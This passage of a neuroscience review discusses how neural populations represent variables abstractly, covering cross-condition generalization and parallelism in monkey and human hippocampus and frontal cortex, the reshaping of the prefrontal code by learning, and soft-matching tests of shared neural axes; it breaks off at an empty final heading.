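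This weakens the case that β makes a network resemble the cortex. In the motion networks, raising β improved disentanglement up to a point, then worsened it, and the best value for the hierarchical network was 0.5, below the ordinary setting of 1. Vafaii and colleagues also avoided Lasso when measuring disentanglement, because the results depended strongly on how heavily the regression penalised its weights. The face study used Lasso and chose the sparsest weights whose prediction error was close to the minimum. This favours solutions in which a cell appears to depend on one unit, particularly when its firing is noisy and its weaker preferences are hard to detect.

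## How a population can keep variables separate when its neurons do not

Even if no face cell tracked a feature that people can name, someone might still read out those features one at a time from the whole population. Cells P and Q, for example, both mix colour and shape, but their joint activity has a separate direction for each. Researchers have looked for this abstract geometry in the hippocampus and frontal lobe of monkeys and people, mostly by testing whether a readout works on conditions left out of its training.

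### Parallel sides and right angles

Suppose again that we train a readout to tell blue from green using only squares. Its weights are the step in activity space from the green square to the blue square, and its boundary lies halfway along that step. For cells P and Q, the step from green to blue is (16, −12) for both shapes, so the same boundary also separates the blue diamond from the green one.

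The colour, shape and match cells place the same four conditions at the corners of a tetrahedron. From the green square to the blue square, the colour cell's rate rises by 20 and the match cell's falls by 20, so a readout trained on the squares subtracts the match cell's rate from the colour cell's. For diamonds this gives 10 − 0 for green and 30 − 20 for blue, which are equal. The readout is at chance on diamonds, even though the population contains a pure colour cell, because the squares alone give no evidence that the match cell should be ignored.

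A readout can generalize poorly even when the sides are parallel. The responses of the colour, shape and linear mixed cells form a parallelogram without right angles. A colour readout trained on squares places the blue diamond about 20 spikes per second on the blue side of the boundary, but the green diamond only about 2 on the green side, because changing a square to a diamond also moves the activity towards "blue". If each neuron's rate varied across trials with a standard deviation of 5, the readout would misclassify about a third of the green diamonds.

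### Measuring abstract geometry

Cross-condition generalization is the accuracy of a readout on conditions left out of its training. It is a harder test than ordinary cross-validation, which holds out some trials but trains on every condition. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, average this accuracy over all choices of training conditions. They call a variable abstract when its average is significantly higher than it would be if the conditions lay at random places in activity space.

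Their second measure, the parallelism score, is the cosine of the angle between a variable's coding directions, such as the green-to-blue steps for squares and for diamonds. It is 1 if the steps are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles, and calculating it requires no readout. If the conditions can be paired in several ways, the score uses the pairing that gives the highest value.

Real populations need not be either perfectly flat or fully tetrahedral. Add to P and Q a match cell that fires at rate d when colour and shape match and is silent otherwise. The green-to-blue step is (16, −12, −d) for squares and (16, −12, d) for diamonds, so the parallelism score for colour is

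(400 − d²) / (400 + d²).

The table assumes independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 spikes per second in every neuron.

| Match cell's rate for a match (d) | Parallelism score for colour | Colour readout trained on squares, accuracy on diamonds | Shattering dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 15 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

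With d at 10, the square is bent enough for a linear readout to detect a match, yet the colour readout still generalizes almost perfectly. Doing both depends on low noise. If the standard deviation is 10, raising d from 0 to 10 lifts the shattering dimensionality from 0.73 to 0.79 but lowers generalization from 0.84 to 0.75. Bernardi and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a cube with displaced corners in a space of 100 neurons. Both measures could be close to 1 when noise was low, but at high noise one fell as the other rose.

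The table covers only one way of choosing the training conditions, and averaging over every choice gives some odd scores when there are only four conditions. The average for colour includes readouts trained on green squares and blue diamonds, which differ in both colour and shape, so these readouts are at chance on the other two conditions. As a result, even a perfectly square arrangement of the four conditions scores only 0.75 for colour. With eight conditions at the corners of a cube, and three from each side in the training set, the score can reach 1. For the match, the square arrangement scores 0 rather than 0.5. A readout trained to label the green square a match and the blue square a mismatch learns to go by colour, and gets both diamonds wrong. A score well below 0.5 therefore also indicates structure, in which a variable's direction reverses between conditions.

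### Monkeys and the hidden context

Bernardi and colleagues recorded from two macaques that had already learned a task with a hidden rule. A monkey held down a button while one of four familiar images appeared for half a second. It had to release the button for two of the images and keep holding it for the other two. Correct responses to two of the images earned a drink, while correct responses to the others only avoided a delay and a repeat of the trial. After 50 to 70 trials, the context changed without warning. The correct action reversed for all four images, and the reward changed for two.

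Nothing signalled a context switch, so the monkeys had to detect it from the outcomes of their actions. A coloured frame at the edge of the screen revealed the context on about a tenth of trials, but never in the first five trials after a switch, and the researchers excluded trials with a frame from their analyses. Just after a switch, the monkeys usually got the first image wrong. They then performed above chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context, so they had inferred that the other rules had changed too.

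Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, one for each combination of context, reward value and correct action. The researchers tested all 35 ways of splitting these conditions into two groups of four. They recorded from 629 neurons in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (on the outer surface of the frontal lobe) and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex (on its inner surface). One 900-millisecond window ended just before neurons could respond to the image, when only the previous trial's value and action were available. Another began 100 milliseconds after the image appeared.

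| | Hippocampus | Dorsolateral prefrontal | Anterior cingulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the image** | | | |
| Context | Abstract | Abstract | Abstract |
| Previous value | Abstract | Abstract | Abstract |
| Previous action | Decodable, not abstract | Abstract | Abstract |
| Shattering dimensionality | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| **After the image** | | | |
| Context | Abstract | Decodable, not abstract | Weakly abstract at most |
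| Value | Abstract | Abstract | Abstract |
| Action | Abstract | Abstract | Abstract |
| Shattering dimensionality | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Decoding accuracy alone is a poor guide to geometry, as the results for context show. In prefrontal cortex after the image appeared, a readout trained on all the conditions identified the context about 90% of the time, but a readout tested on conditions left out of its training was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the image appeared, context was about equally decodable, but a readout tested on left-out conditions was right about 80% of the time.

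The demands of the task may explain the change after the image appears. The context reverses the correct action for every image, so the brain has to combine image and context nonlinearly to choose an action. Nonlinear mixing bends the geometry, as the match cell does. Bernardi and colleagues suggest this explanation but could not test it, because the interval between recognising the image and choosing the action was too short.

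The recorded geometry fell between a random arrangement and a perfect box. It resembled the bent square in the table, in which a few variables generalize but most other splits are still decodable. The researchers compared the recordings with simulated populations whose eight conditions lay at the corners of a box, with sides chosen to reproduce the generalization scores for context, value and action. In all 100 simulations for each area, the shattering dimensionality was lower than in the recordings.

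A population can also make a variable abstract by clustering, with all the patterns for one context close together and far from those for the other. Clustering generalizes well but leaves little room for other variables. The distances between patterns were consistent with clustering by context mainly in the hippocampus. In the frontal areas, context barely showed up in these distances although it generalized, as it would if the two contexts lay on the two close faces of a flattened box.

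Bernardi and colleagues found that few neurons specialized in a single variable. When they plotted each neuron's contribution to reading one variable against its contribution to reading another, the points spread fairly evenly over all proportions instead of gathering near the axes. Removing the most purely selective neurons one after another reduced generalization about as fast as removing the neurons with the largest overall contributions, pure or not. The abstract geometry therefore did not depend mainly on a few purely selective neurons.

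### Geometry and mistakes

When the monkeys made errors, generalization for context before the image appeared was lower in all three areas, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex. All three drops were statistically significant. Ordinary decoding of context fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same areas, but none of these drops was significant. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that performance was related to the geometry but not to how well context could be decoded.

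The results support only part of that conclusion. Generalization was lower on error trials, but in the two frontal areas ordinary decoding fell by nearly as much. The well-trained monkeys rarely made errors, so the decoding estimates were about three times as uncertain, which is why the drop in decoding was not statistically significant. The results therefore do not show that the monkeys still had the information and lost only its arrangement.

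Inferring the new rules does not require an abstract code for context either. Bernardi and colleagues point out that an animal could instead store a large table of possible trial sequences and look up the right response.

### Can averaging or a small design create order?

Averaging over trials can make the arrangement of activity patterns look tidier than it is on any single trial. Bernardi and colleagues guarded against this by testing their readouts on single-trial spike counts. The parallelism score uses only average rates and ignores the shape of the noise, but it largely agreed with the generalization scores. The researchers had recorded relatively few neurons simultaneously, so they built each "trial" by drawing every neuron's spike count separately. As in the 2013 study of prefrontal dimensionality, this discards fluctuations that neurons share. If shared fluctuations ran along the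 direction that encodes context, context would be harder to read in the living brain than in the assembled population.

With so few conditions, scores can also be high by chance. A few of the 35 splits may generalize by luck, and choosing the best of the 24 possible pairings raises the parallelism score. The researchers had singled out context, value and action in advance. To estimate chance for the generalization scores, they moved the eight average patterns to random positions, keeping their overall spread and much of the noise structure. For the parallelism score, they shuffled the condition labels separately for each neuron and repeated the whole calculation, including the choice of the best pairing.

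They also tried the measures on an artificial network where they knew which variables should stand out. The network learned to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Linear readouts of its last hidden layer could make all 35 splits of the digits into two groups of four with high accuracy, but only the readouts for the two trained splits generalized better than chance.

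These controls make it unlikely that the order is an artefact of the statistics, but they cannot show how the population represents variables that the experiment did not vary. An area could keep context, value and action separate in this task and still mix them with a fourth variable, such as the animal's thirst.

Walters (2020), in a commentary that shares the study's title, *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, raises a problem that the shuffles do not address. Trials in the same context came in blocks, so a readout for context might be detecting the passage of time. If a neuron's firing rate drifts slowly, it may happen to be higher in one context's blocks by a similar amount for every image, which would look like an abstract code. Shuffling individual trials removes the drift along with the context, so it underestimates this effect.

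Two features of the experiment reduce the concern. The contexts alternated many times in a session, so a slow drift would affect both. Drift should also persist when an image appears, but the code for context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex stopped generalizing then. A stricter control would keep the trial order and shift the block boundaries.

Walters also asks whether a nonlinear decoder might capture aspects of behaviour that a linear one misses. A linear test can underestimate what the brain could extract, because a downstream network might recognise context from a tangled code. But if a linear readout generalises, a very simple circuit could in principle do the same.

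The decoder was not trained on the held-out conditions, but the monkeys had experienced all eight conditions many times. Bernardi and colleagues assume that how well a decoder generalizes predicts how well an animal generalizes in new situations, and say that testing this would require experiments with many new situations. The monkeys were already experts when recording began, so the study cannot show when the geometry formed.

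### People who worked out the rule

In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) adapted the hidden-context task for people who were still learning it. The 17 participants had epilepsy, and doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The researchers recorded more than 3,000 neurons in the hippocampus, the amygdala (a neighbouring structure involved in emotion), the medial frontal cortex and the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe.

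*The shape of our thoughts*, the researchers' own account of the study, describes a task in which each image had a correct button, left or right, and a reward of 5 or 25 cents. Both depended on a context that participants could not see. After the context switched, someone who understood the structure could make one mistake and then respond correctly to images not yet seen in the new context. Only some participants learned to do this.

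In sessions with successful inference, hippocampal activity encoded the hidden context, and a readout for context generalized to new conditions. Image features were also represented abstractly. This abstract geometry was absent before participants could infer, and the researchers did not find it in any other region they studied. According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought*, the planes formed by the activity patterns for each context became parallel as inference improved.

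The images and buttons alone cannot explain this geometry, because participants who failed to infer the rule saw the same images and pressed the same buttons. The comparison does not show that the geometry caused the inference, since participants who worked out the rule may also have been more attentive, or less affected by illness and medication.

Some participants received verbal instructions giving the correct responses and rewards in both contexts. Their hippocampal geometry was similar to that of participants who learned by trial and error. This makes it less likely that the geometry reflects a particular history of rewards and errors, and suggests that people can acquire it quickly.

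Bernardi and colleagues found the geometry in monkeys' frontal areas as well as the hippocampus, whereas Courellis and colleagues found it only in the hippocampus in humans. This could be because the monkeys had trained for a long time, while the human participants learned during a hospital stay. The recording sites could also explain the difference, since the human frontal recordings came from the medial frontal cortex and not the dorsolateral area that the monkey study covered. A test of a few hundred neurons can also miss a weak effect.

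*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* gives another reason not to assume that human hippocampal cells signal context in general. Nine patients learned four short stories, which placed each of two familiar people in two different contexts, while researchers recorded 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala. Responses to a person did not depend on the story's context. This does not contradict Courellis and colleagues, because the context in their task determined which button was correct.

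A study in mice seems at first to reverse the roles of the two regions. Samborska, Butler and colleagues (2022, *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*) trained mice on a series of problems with the same structure but with the ports in different places. A mouse poked its nose into one port to start a trial and then chose between two others, one of which was more likely to give a reward until the odds reversed. Many of the 556 recorded neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex kept the same role across problems, such as firing at the starting port wherever it was. The responses of the 345 hippocampal neurons depended much more on the layout, and some neurons changed their responses completely.

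These results are compatible because the studies tested generalization across different things. In monkeys and humans, the test was whether the code for context carried over from one image to another within a fixed set. In mice, it was whether the code for a step in the task carried over to a new physical layout. Experimenters who call a variable abstract in some brain area therefore also need to say which conditions they held out.

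### Several positions at once in the human hippocampus

The tasks described so far used variables with two values. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) studied continuous variables in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*. Twenty-one epilepsy patients used a joystick to chase coloured squares, the "prey", around a screen. Many trials had two prey, and the player pursued one of them. The researchers recorded 726 hippocampal neurons and fitted each neuron's firing rate with a model that included the positions of all the moving objects.

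About 29% of the neurons tracked the player's own position on the screen, 26% tracked the chosen prey's position and 19% tracked the unchosen prey's. These groups overlapped heavily, and the neurons did not divide into those that preferred the player and those that preferred the prey. A change in a single neuron's firing rate would therefore be ambiguous to a downstream reader, because movement of any of the objects could have caused it.

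The population activity was less ambiguous, because position maps for the player and for each prey occupied nearly separate subspaces. The subspaces for the player and the chosen prey scored 0.15 on an index where 0 means that two subspaces are at right angles and 1 means that they coincide. The researchers could still predict one map from another with a linear transformation. For the player and the chosen prey, it explained 29% of the variation at held-out positions.

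The researchers trained a readout to distinguish whether one object was on the left or right side of the screen, then applied it to another object to test whether the code for position transferred. Six of the patients also wore eye trackers, so the analysis could include where they were looking.

| Readout trained on the position of | Tested on the position of | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Chosen prey | 0.73 |
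| Player | Unchosen prey | 0.32 |
| Chosen prey | Unchosen prey | 0.26 |
| Gaze | Player | 0.79 |
| Gaze | Chosen prey | 0.62 |
| Gaze | Unchosen prey | 0.44 (not significant) |

Chericoni and colleagues interpret the scores of 0.32 and 0.26 as a reversed code. A readout with these scores would be right 68% or 74% of the time if it swapped its left and right answers. On this interpretation, the hippocampus uses one spatial layout for several objects and flips it for the prey that the player is ignoring.

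The scores may have a simpler explanation. The researchers got activity "for the player" and "for the prey" by sorting the same spikes by the position of one object or the other. Someone chasing a prey is usually near it, so a readout that detected only the player's side of the screen would often be right about the chosen prey's side. If the unchosen prey tended to be on the opposite side, the same readout would score below 0.5 for it. The researchers acknowledge that gaze was closely tied to the positions of the objects.

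The single-neuron model can partly separate correlated positions, and it assigned many neurons to the prey. But the readouts used the sorted firing rates directly, without that correction. The shuffle test, which scrambled the left and right labels, shows that the scores are not due to chance. It does not show whether they come from a shared code or from correlated positions. A test restricted to moments when the player and the prey were on opposite sides of the screen could distinguish the two.

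## How learning changes the prefrontal code

Most of the monkeys described so far had mastered their tasks before researchers recorded from their prefrontal neurons, and expert codes differ. The 2013 study by Rigotti and colleagues found the maximum dimensionality, while an older view holds that prefrontal neurons adapt to the current task and represent little else. Both could be right if they describe different stages of learning. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* tested this idea by recording from two macaques, starting with their first session on a new task.

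### One rule from scratch

The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape, and the XOR of the two predicted the reward, which came after a blue square or a green diamond but not after the other two combinations. The shapes could be narrow or broad, but width did not predict the reward. The monkeys only had to keep looking at the centre of the screen. Looking away ended the trial, and over the sessions they increasingly did this on unrewarded trials rather than rewarded ones. They also became worse at picking out unrewarded trials just after the colour had changed, but not after the shape had changed. This suggests that they used colour as a cue to what the shapes meant, rather than simply memorising the four combinations.

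The researchers recorded 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, moving the electrodes before every session to find new neurons. They divided each monkey's sessions into four learning stages and pooled the two animals' neurons within each stage.

### Random and minimal selectivity

The researchers plotted each neuron by its regression coefficients for colour, shape and the XOR, and compared the cloud of points with two models. In the random model the cloud is round, so every combination of the three variables is equally likely. In the minimal model the coefficients for colour and shape are zero, and neurons differ only in how strongly they respond to the XOR.

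Every neuron in the minimal model has the same response pattern as the match cell, but stronger, weaker or inverted. Each neuron therefore has nonlinear mixed selectivity for colour and shape. Yet the population's activity varies along only one direction, and a linear readout can recover the XOR of colour and shape but neither colour nor shape itself.

The minimal model follows from an energy cost, as Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the prefrontal cortex*, the preprint of the same study, derive. Let colour c and shape s each be +1 or −1, and write the population's activity as

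x = β₀ + β₁c + β₂s + β₃cs + noise,

where each β is a list with one number per neuron. Averaged over the two conditions with cs = 1, the activity is β₀ + β₃. Averaged over the two with cs = −1, it is β₀ − β₃. Only β₃ separates rewarded from unrewarded trials. The energy, measured as the squared length of x and averaged over the four conditions, is

‖β₀‖² + ‖β₁‖² + ‖β₂‖² + ‖β₃‖² + a constant for the noise.

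The population that can tell the outcomes apart with the least activity has only one nonzero coefficient, β₃, for the interaction of colour and shape. Real neurons also need a baseline because firing rates cannot be negative, but the best coefficients for colour and shape alone remain zero.

The researchers also trained artificial networks on the task. Ten networks with a strong penalty on firing rates ended up with minimal selectivity, and ten without a penalty ended up with random mixing. The networks received the XOR as an input, so they show which variables a population keeps when high firing rates are penalized, but not how a brain computes the XOR.

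### What changed over learning

The researchers compared the recordings with the models by measuring how much each coefficient varied across neurons and how the coefficients varied together. In the first stage, the distribution of coefficients was indistinguishable from the random model's. By the fourth, it had moved significantly away from the random model's and towards the minimal model's.

Linear readouts also became worse at identifying colour, shape and the irrelevant width between the first and last stages, but no worse at identifying the XOR. Shattering dimensionality over the eight combinations of colour, shape and width fell (p = 0.01). The share of variance in the condition averages explained by the largest principal component rose from 47% to 58%. In a strictly minimal population, that component would explain all the variance apart from noise, so the code had probably moved only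 part of the way towards a minimal one.

A weakness of these results is that the XOR corresponded one-to-one with reward, so a neuron that simply anticipated a drink would look like an XOR neuron. *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, a second analysis of the same 376 neurons, left out the reward period for this reason. Wójcik and colleagues checked their conclusion on recordings from Christos Constantinidis's laboratory, made before and after four monkeys learned to report whether two successive shapes matched. A correct answer earned a reward whether or not the shapes matched, so anticipation of reward could not produce a match signal. Learning again moved selectivity towards the minimal model.

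### New colours under the old rule

In the second experiment, the researchers added pink and khaki trials to the blue and green ones, in random order, and recorded 356 more neurons. One new colour gave the shapes the same meaning as blue, and the other gave them the same meaning as green. Each colour therefore signalled one of two shape rules, called its context, and belonged to either the old or the new set. Of these two variables, only context mattered for predicting the reward. The researchers analysed the period before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet know whether a reward was coming.

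In the first stage, the neurons responded mainly to whether a colour was old or new, which the researchers interpret as a reaction to novelty. In the second stage, their selectivity looked randomly mixed, and in the last two stages it moved towards a minimal code for context. Over learning, the set and its interaction with context became harder to decode, while context stayed equally decodable.

The arrangement of the context code changed, but the amount of information did not. The researchers estimated each neuron's preference between blue and green and its preference between pink and khaki. Across neurons, the correlation between these two preferences rose from −0.15 in the first stage (not significantly different from zero) to 0.37 in the last. A context readout trained on one pair of colours also became better at classifying the other pair, and by the end it did about as well on that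 pair as on the one it was trained on.

A correlation of 0.37 means that a neuron's preference in one pair accounts for about 14% of the variation in its preference in the other, although noise in the estimates lowers that figure. The population therefore had a much more dependable code for context than its typical neuron did. Shape coding also became more consistent between the two sets, with the correlation rising from 0.15 to 0.48.

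The XOR generalized between sets from the start. The researchers attribute this to the shapes, which were the same in both sets. Anticipation of reward could also explain it, since the XOR was still correlated with reward when this code appeared. The context result does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that the prefrontal cortex learned an abstract geometry.

### Why experts can have either code

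Wójcik and colleagues propose that the prefrontal cortex starts with a high-dimensional code, from which every possible rule can be read, and reduces its dimensionality once it is clear which rule matters. This reconciles the two views of the prefrontal cortex only if something else explains why the code in the expert monkeys in the 2013 study still had the maximum dimensionality.

The difference between the tasks plausibly explains why dimensionality dropped on error trials in 2013 but with learning in 2026. The XOR task turns four combinations of colour and shape into one yes-or-no prediction, so an expert can discard both features after making the prediction. The recognition and recall tasks of 2013 depended on both objects and their order, so discarding any of this would have led to mistakes. On this account, the results do not conflict, because the 2013 drop removed combinations that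 the task needed, while the 2026 drop removed distinctions that the XOR task did not need.

Wójcik and colleagues also point to training. Their monkeys were given the whole task in the first session, and width was never relevant. Other laboratories often teach a task in parts or alternate between rules in blocks, so a feature that is irrelevant now may matter later. Wójcik and colleagues expect that animals switching between conflicting tasks would keep a high-dimensional code, but an experiment with one rule cannot test that or separate the effect of the training schedule from the effect of how much information the task requires.

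### Limits of the experiment

The monkeys only watched and made no choices, so the experiment cannot show that the learned code guided a decision. The data were pooled from only two animals, so it is also hard to know how widely the pattern holds. Several of the changes are modest. For example, the fall in colour decoding has a one-sided p-value of 0.029, which would roughly double in a two-sided test.

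Every session sampled new neurons, so the study did not follow any individual neuron through learning, and the late populations could differ from the early ones for other reasons. The researchers advanced each electrode by at least 62.5 micrometres before every session, or about 1.5 millimetres over a monkey's 25 sessions. That is a large part of the thickness of the cortex, so late neurons tended to lie deeper than early ones. Depth alone is unlikely to explain the results, because randomly mixed selectivity reappeared after the researchers introduced the new colours, when the electrodes were deeper than ever. The match-to-sample recordings are a further check, because they came from another laboratory with different electrodes.

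In the second experiment, the neurons lost information about the set but kept information about context, although both came from the same four colours. Familiarity could also weaken the response to a picture a monkey has seen thousands of times, but a general loss of interest in colour would have reduced both kinds of information.

### Recordings before and after training

Other work on Constantinidis's recordings seems to show the opposite effect of learning. *Emergence of Non-Linear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training* (Dang, Jaffe and colleagues, 2020) compared lateral prefrontal neurons from monkeys that had only watched stimuli with neurons from monkeys that had learned to judge them. Two stimuli appeared in sequence, and the trained monkeys reported whether they matched, in location in one task and in shape in another. The study sampled about 1,100 to 1,600 neurons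 for each task and stage.

| | Location task, before → after training | Shape task, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| **While the second stimulus was on screen** | | |
| Nonlinear mixed neurons | 6.2% → 12.3% | 5.8% → 6.7% |
| Dimensionality | 5.7 → 10.3 | 2.7 → 2.7 |
| **In the delay after it** | | |
| Pure neurons | 10.6% → 14.8% | 9.0% → 22.6% |
| Nonlinear mixed neurons | 2.8% → 6.2% | 4.2% → 4.6% |
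| Dimensionality | 3.3 → 6.3 | 2.4 → 2.1 |

The test for mixing has a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so percentages near that level are weak evidence that any neuron mixes. The clearest increase was for location, where the share of mixed neurons rose from 6.2% to 12.3%. This increase was concentrated in the mid-dorsal prefrontal cortex, where the share rose from 8.2% to 21.8%.

The two studies also count mixing differently. Wójcik and colleagues describe a trial by its first and second stimuli, and the match is the interaction between them. Dang and colleagues describe it by the second stimulus and whether it matched. Each second stimulus followed either an identical stimulus or one fixed alternative, so knowing the second stimulus and the match reveals the first. The same neuron can therefore get opposite labels:

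| What the neuron tracks | Label using first and second stimulus | Label using second stimulus and match |
|---|---|---|
| First stimulus only | Pure | Nonlinear mixed |
| Second stimulus only | Pure | Pure |
| Match only | Nonlinear mixed | Pure |

Dang and colleagues classify a neuron that only remembers the first location as nonlinear mixed. Training monkeys to remember locations could have raised the number of nonlinear mixed neurons by producing more such neurons. Neurons that signal only a match, the kind the minimal model predicts, would instead have added to the pure neurons, which more than doubled during the delay of the shape task.

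Both studies used a shape-matching task from the same laboratory, probably with overlapping recordings, and neither found that learning expanded the code for shapes. Dimensionality did not change while the second shape was on screen and was slightly lower afterwards.

In the location task, by contrast, dimensionality nearly doubled to ten, which relabelling variables cannot cause. A population that represented only the match would have one or two dimensions. Part of the increase may come from stronger signals, because the method counts only dimensions it can reproduce on held-out trials and can miss weak ones. Even so, the trained neurons kept far more information about location than the minimal model allows.

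The studies also had different starting points, since the monkeys in the matching study had no reason to care about the stimuli before training, while in the XOR study the stimuli predicted rewards from the first session. Mixing might rise when a task begins and fall as the animal masters it, as it did in the second XOR experiment, and a single before-and-after comparison would miss this. Work on mice is compatible with a rise from a naive baseline. According to *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mixed cells in the posterior cortex emerged with learning in a task that required mice to combine two cues. The comparison group ran through the same maze past the same cues but never learned to use them.

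Trained monkeys perform a task that naive ones only watch, so their neurons' responses could differ because of the performance itself rather than any lasting effect of learning. Dang and colleagues checked this by comparing the same neurons during passive viewing and active performance after training. Nonlinear mixed neurons made up 9.3% in the passive condition and 11.7% in the active one, not a significant difference. However, the sample was small, and *Anterior-posterior gradient of plasticity in primate prefrontal cortex*, which describes recordings of this kind from the same laboratory, reports that they came mainly from more anterior and ventral areas. Most of the growth in mixing occurred outside those areas.

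Two further results weaken the idea that mixing grows with the demands of a task. Monkeys had no more nonlinear mixed neurons when they had to remember both location and shape than when they had to remember only shape. Mixing was also no lower on error trials, in contrast to the 2013 result, although Dang and colleagues caution that they had few error trials and that mixing was already low. Tuning to location was stronger on error trials, which they suggest may reflect irrelevant information taking up memory.

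### From sensory to frontal areas

Dimensionality can also fall from one area to the next within a single trial. *Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex* (von Nicolai, Brincat and colleagues, 2018) compared six areas of the monkey cortex. According to MIT News' *As brain extracts meaning from vision, study tracks progression of processing*, a shape cued the monkey to judge either the colour or the motion of the stimulus that followed. The monkey then looked left for green or upward motion and right for red or downward motion.

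Activity in the visual areas MT and V4 closely followed the sensory input, while the lateral prefrontal cortex mostly represented the rule and the category. Intermediate areas represented a mixture of both. Dimensionality fell from sensory to intermediate to frontal areas. Earl Miller, a senior researcher on this study who also worked on the 2013 one, suggests that prefrontal neurons can take on whatever dimensionality a goal requires. This fits the comparison of the XOR and memory tasks, since here too the monkey could discard the exact colour or direction once it had a category.

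Other comparisons between areas suggest the opposite. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found more nonlinear mixed neurons in the prefrontal cortex of macaques than in the parietal cortex, which comes earlier in the pathway. This is compatible with a low-dimensional prefrontal code, because many neurons can share the same nonlinear response, as they do in the minimal model. The mouse recordings of Posani and colleagues are harder to reconcile with such a code, because dimensionality was higher in regions with weaker groups of neurons, and these tended to be the more cognitive regions. The two studies differ in species, task and measure. The choice of stimuli may also matter, because a sensory area can show many dimensions only if the experimenter varies many sensory features, and the mice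 saw one kind of stimulus that changed only in side and contrast.

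## Testing whether the neurons' own axes are special

Many different sets of neurons can give a population the same geometry. The colour and shape cells, for example, give the same geometry as the mixed cells P and Q. If only the geometry matters, each animal's set should be an arbitrary choice among these. If it matters which neurons carry the code, different animals should end up with similar sets.

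### The rotation test

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, call these possibilities the arbitrary basis hypothesis and the convergent basis hypothesis. A basis is a set of axes for a space. To test the hypotheses, a researcher shows two systems the same stimuli and pairs their neurons to maximize the average correlation between partners. The researcher then rotates one system's activity space at random and repeats the pairing. If the original axes were arbitrary, the rotated ones should match about as well on average. If the match gets worse, the two systems share axes as well as geometry.

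The test detects axes that different animals share, whether or not people can name what those axes track. Suppose that two monkeys each have one colour cell and one shape cell, and that the matching cells have a correlation of 1. Rotating the second monkey's activity space by about 37 degrees replaces its cells with P and Q, which each mix colour and shape. The best pairing is now the colour cell with P and the shape cell with Q, each with a correlation of 0.8. But if both monkeys had started with P and Q, their cells would also have had correlations of 1, and the same rotation would have lowered them to 0.8.

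Two populations rarely have the same number of neurons, so Khosla and Williams let a neuron divide its weight among several partners, a method they call soft matching. A simpler rule pairs every neuron with its best partner and allows repeats, but this makes large networks look similar to almost everything. If a large network contains copies of all the neurons of two unrelated small ones, it matches each of them perfectly under the simpler rule but scores 0.5 under soft matching.

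### Why common comparisons miss a rotation

Representational similarity analysis measures the distances between a system's activity patterns and compares them with the distances in another system. These distances are the same for the colour and shape cells as for P and Q. Linear regression predicts each neuron in one system from a weighted sum of the neurons in the other, and the weights can undo any rotation. For example, 0.8P − 0.6Q + 16 reproduces the colour cell exactly. Two systems can therefore score high on either measure even if their individual neurons respond very differently.

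*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) raises a related concern that linear regression is flexible enough to fit the wrong mechanism as well as the right one. Khosla and Williams found signs of this when they compared four object-recognition networks with fMRI responses from four people who had each seen 1,000 images three times. Regression gave similar scores for every network and for all three visual pathways. Soft matching gave higher scores to the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, and within that pathway to convolutional networks than to transformers, a newer design. The researchers expected these results, but that is only weak evidence that the stricter measure is more accurate.

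### Shared axes in networks and brains

Khosla and Williams ran the rotation test on image-recognition networks trained from different random starting points. The networks' units matched best along their original axes, and the match declined steadily as the researchers rotated one network's activity space further towards a random orientation. This happened in early and late layers, between networks with different architectures, and between networks trained on different sets of images.

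Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, repeated the test with a method that can leave units unpaired. In a simulation, they compared a reference population of 100 units with one that contained all 100 plus 60 units of pure noise, and with another that shared only 80. Ordinary soft matching gave the second population a higher score (0.42 against 0.34) because it had to pair the noise units. The new method gave the first a higher score (0.72 against 0.65). In two networks trained on a large set of photographs, rotation lowered the match at every convolutional layer, even among the best-matched units.

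For brains, the main evidence is *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract that follows a 2024 preprint by Khosla, Williams, Josh McDermott and Nancy Kanwisher. The researchers found that axes were consistent between individuals in several types of recordings from different brain systems, between artificial networks, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of sensory input. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is better evidence that shared axes exist than that they account for much of the tuning. The researchers also report that the shared axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to downstream areas, and improve generalization under biologically realistic constraints.

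Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* that networks form units selective for a category even with no information about how much it matters to people. They therefore look for the cause of shared axes for faces, places or food in structural constraints rather than in these categories' importance. One such constraint is the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its output.

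### How a match can mislead

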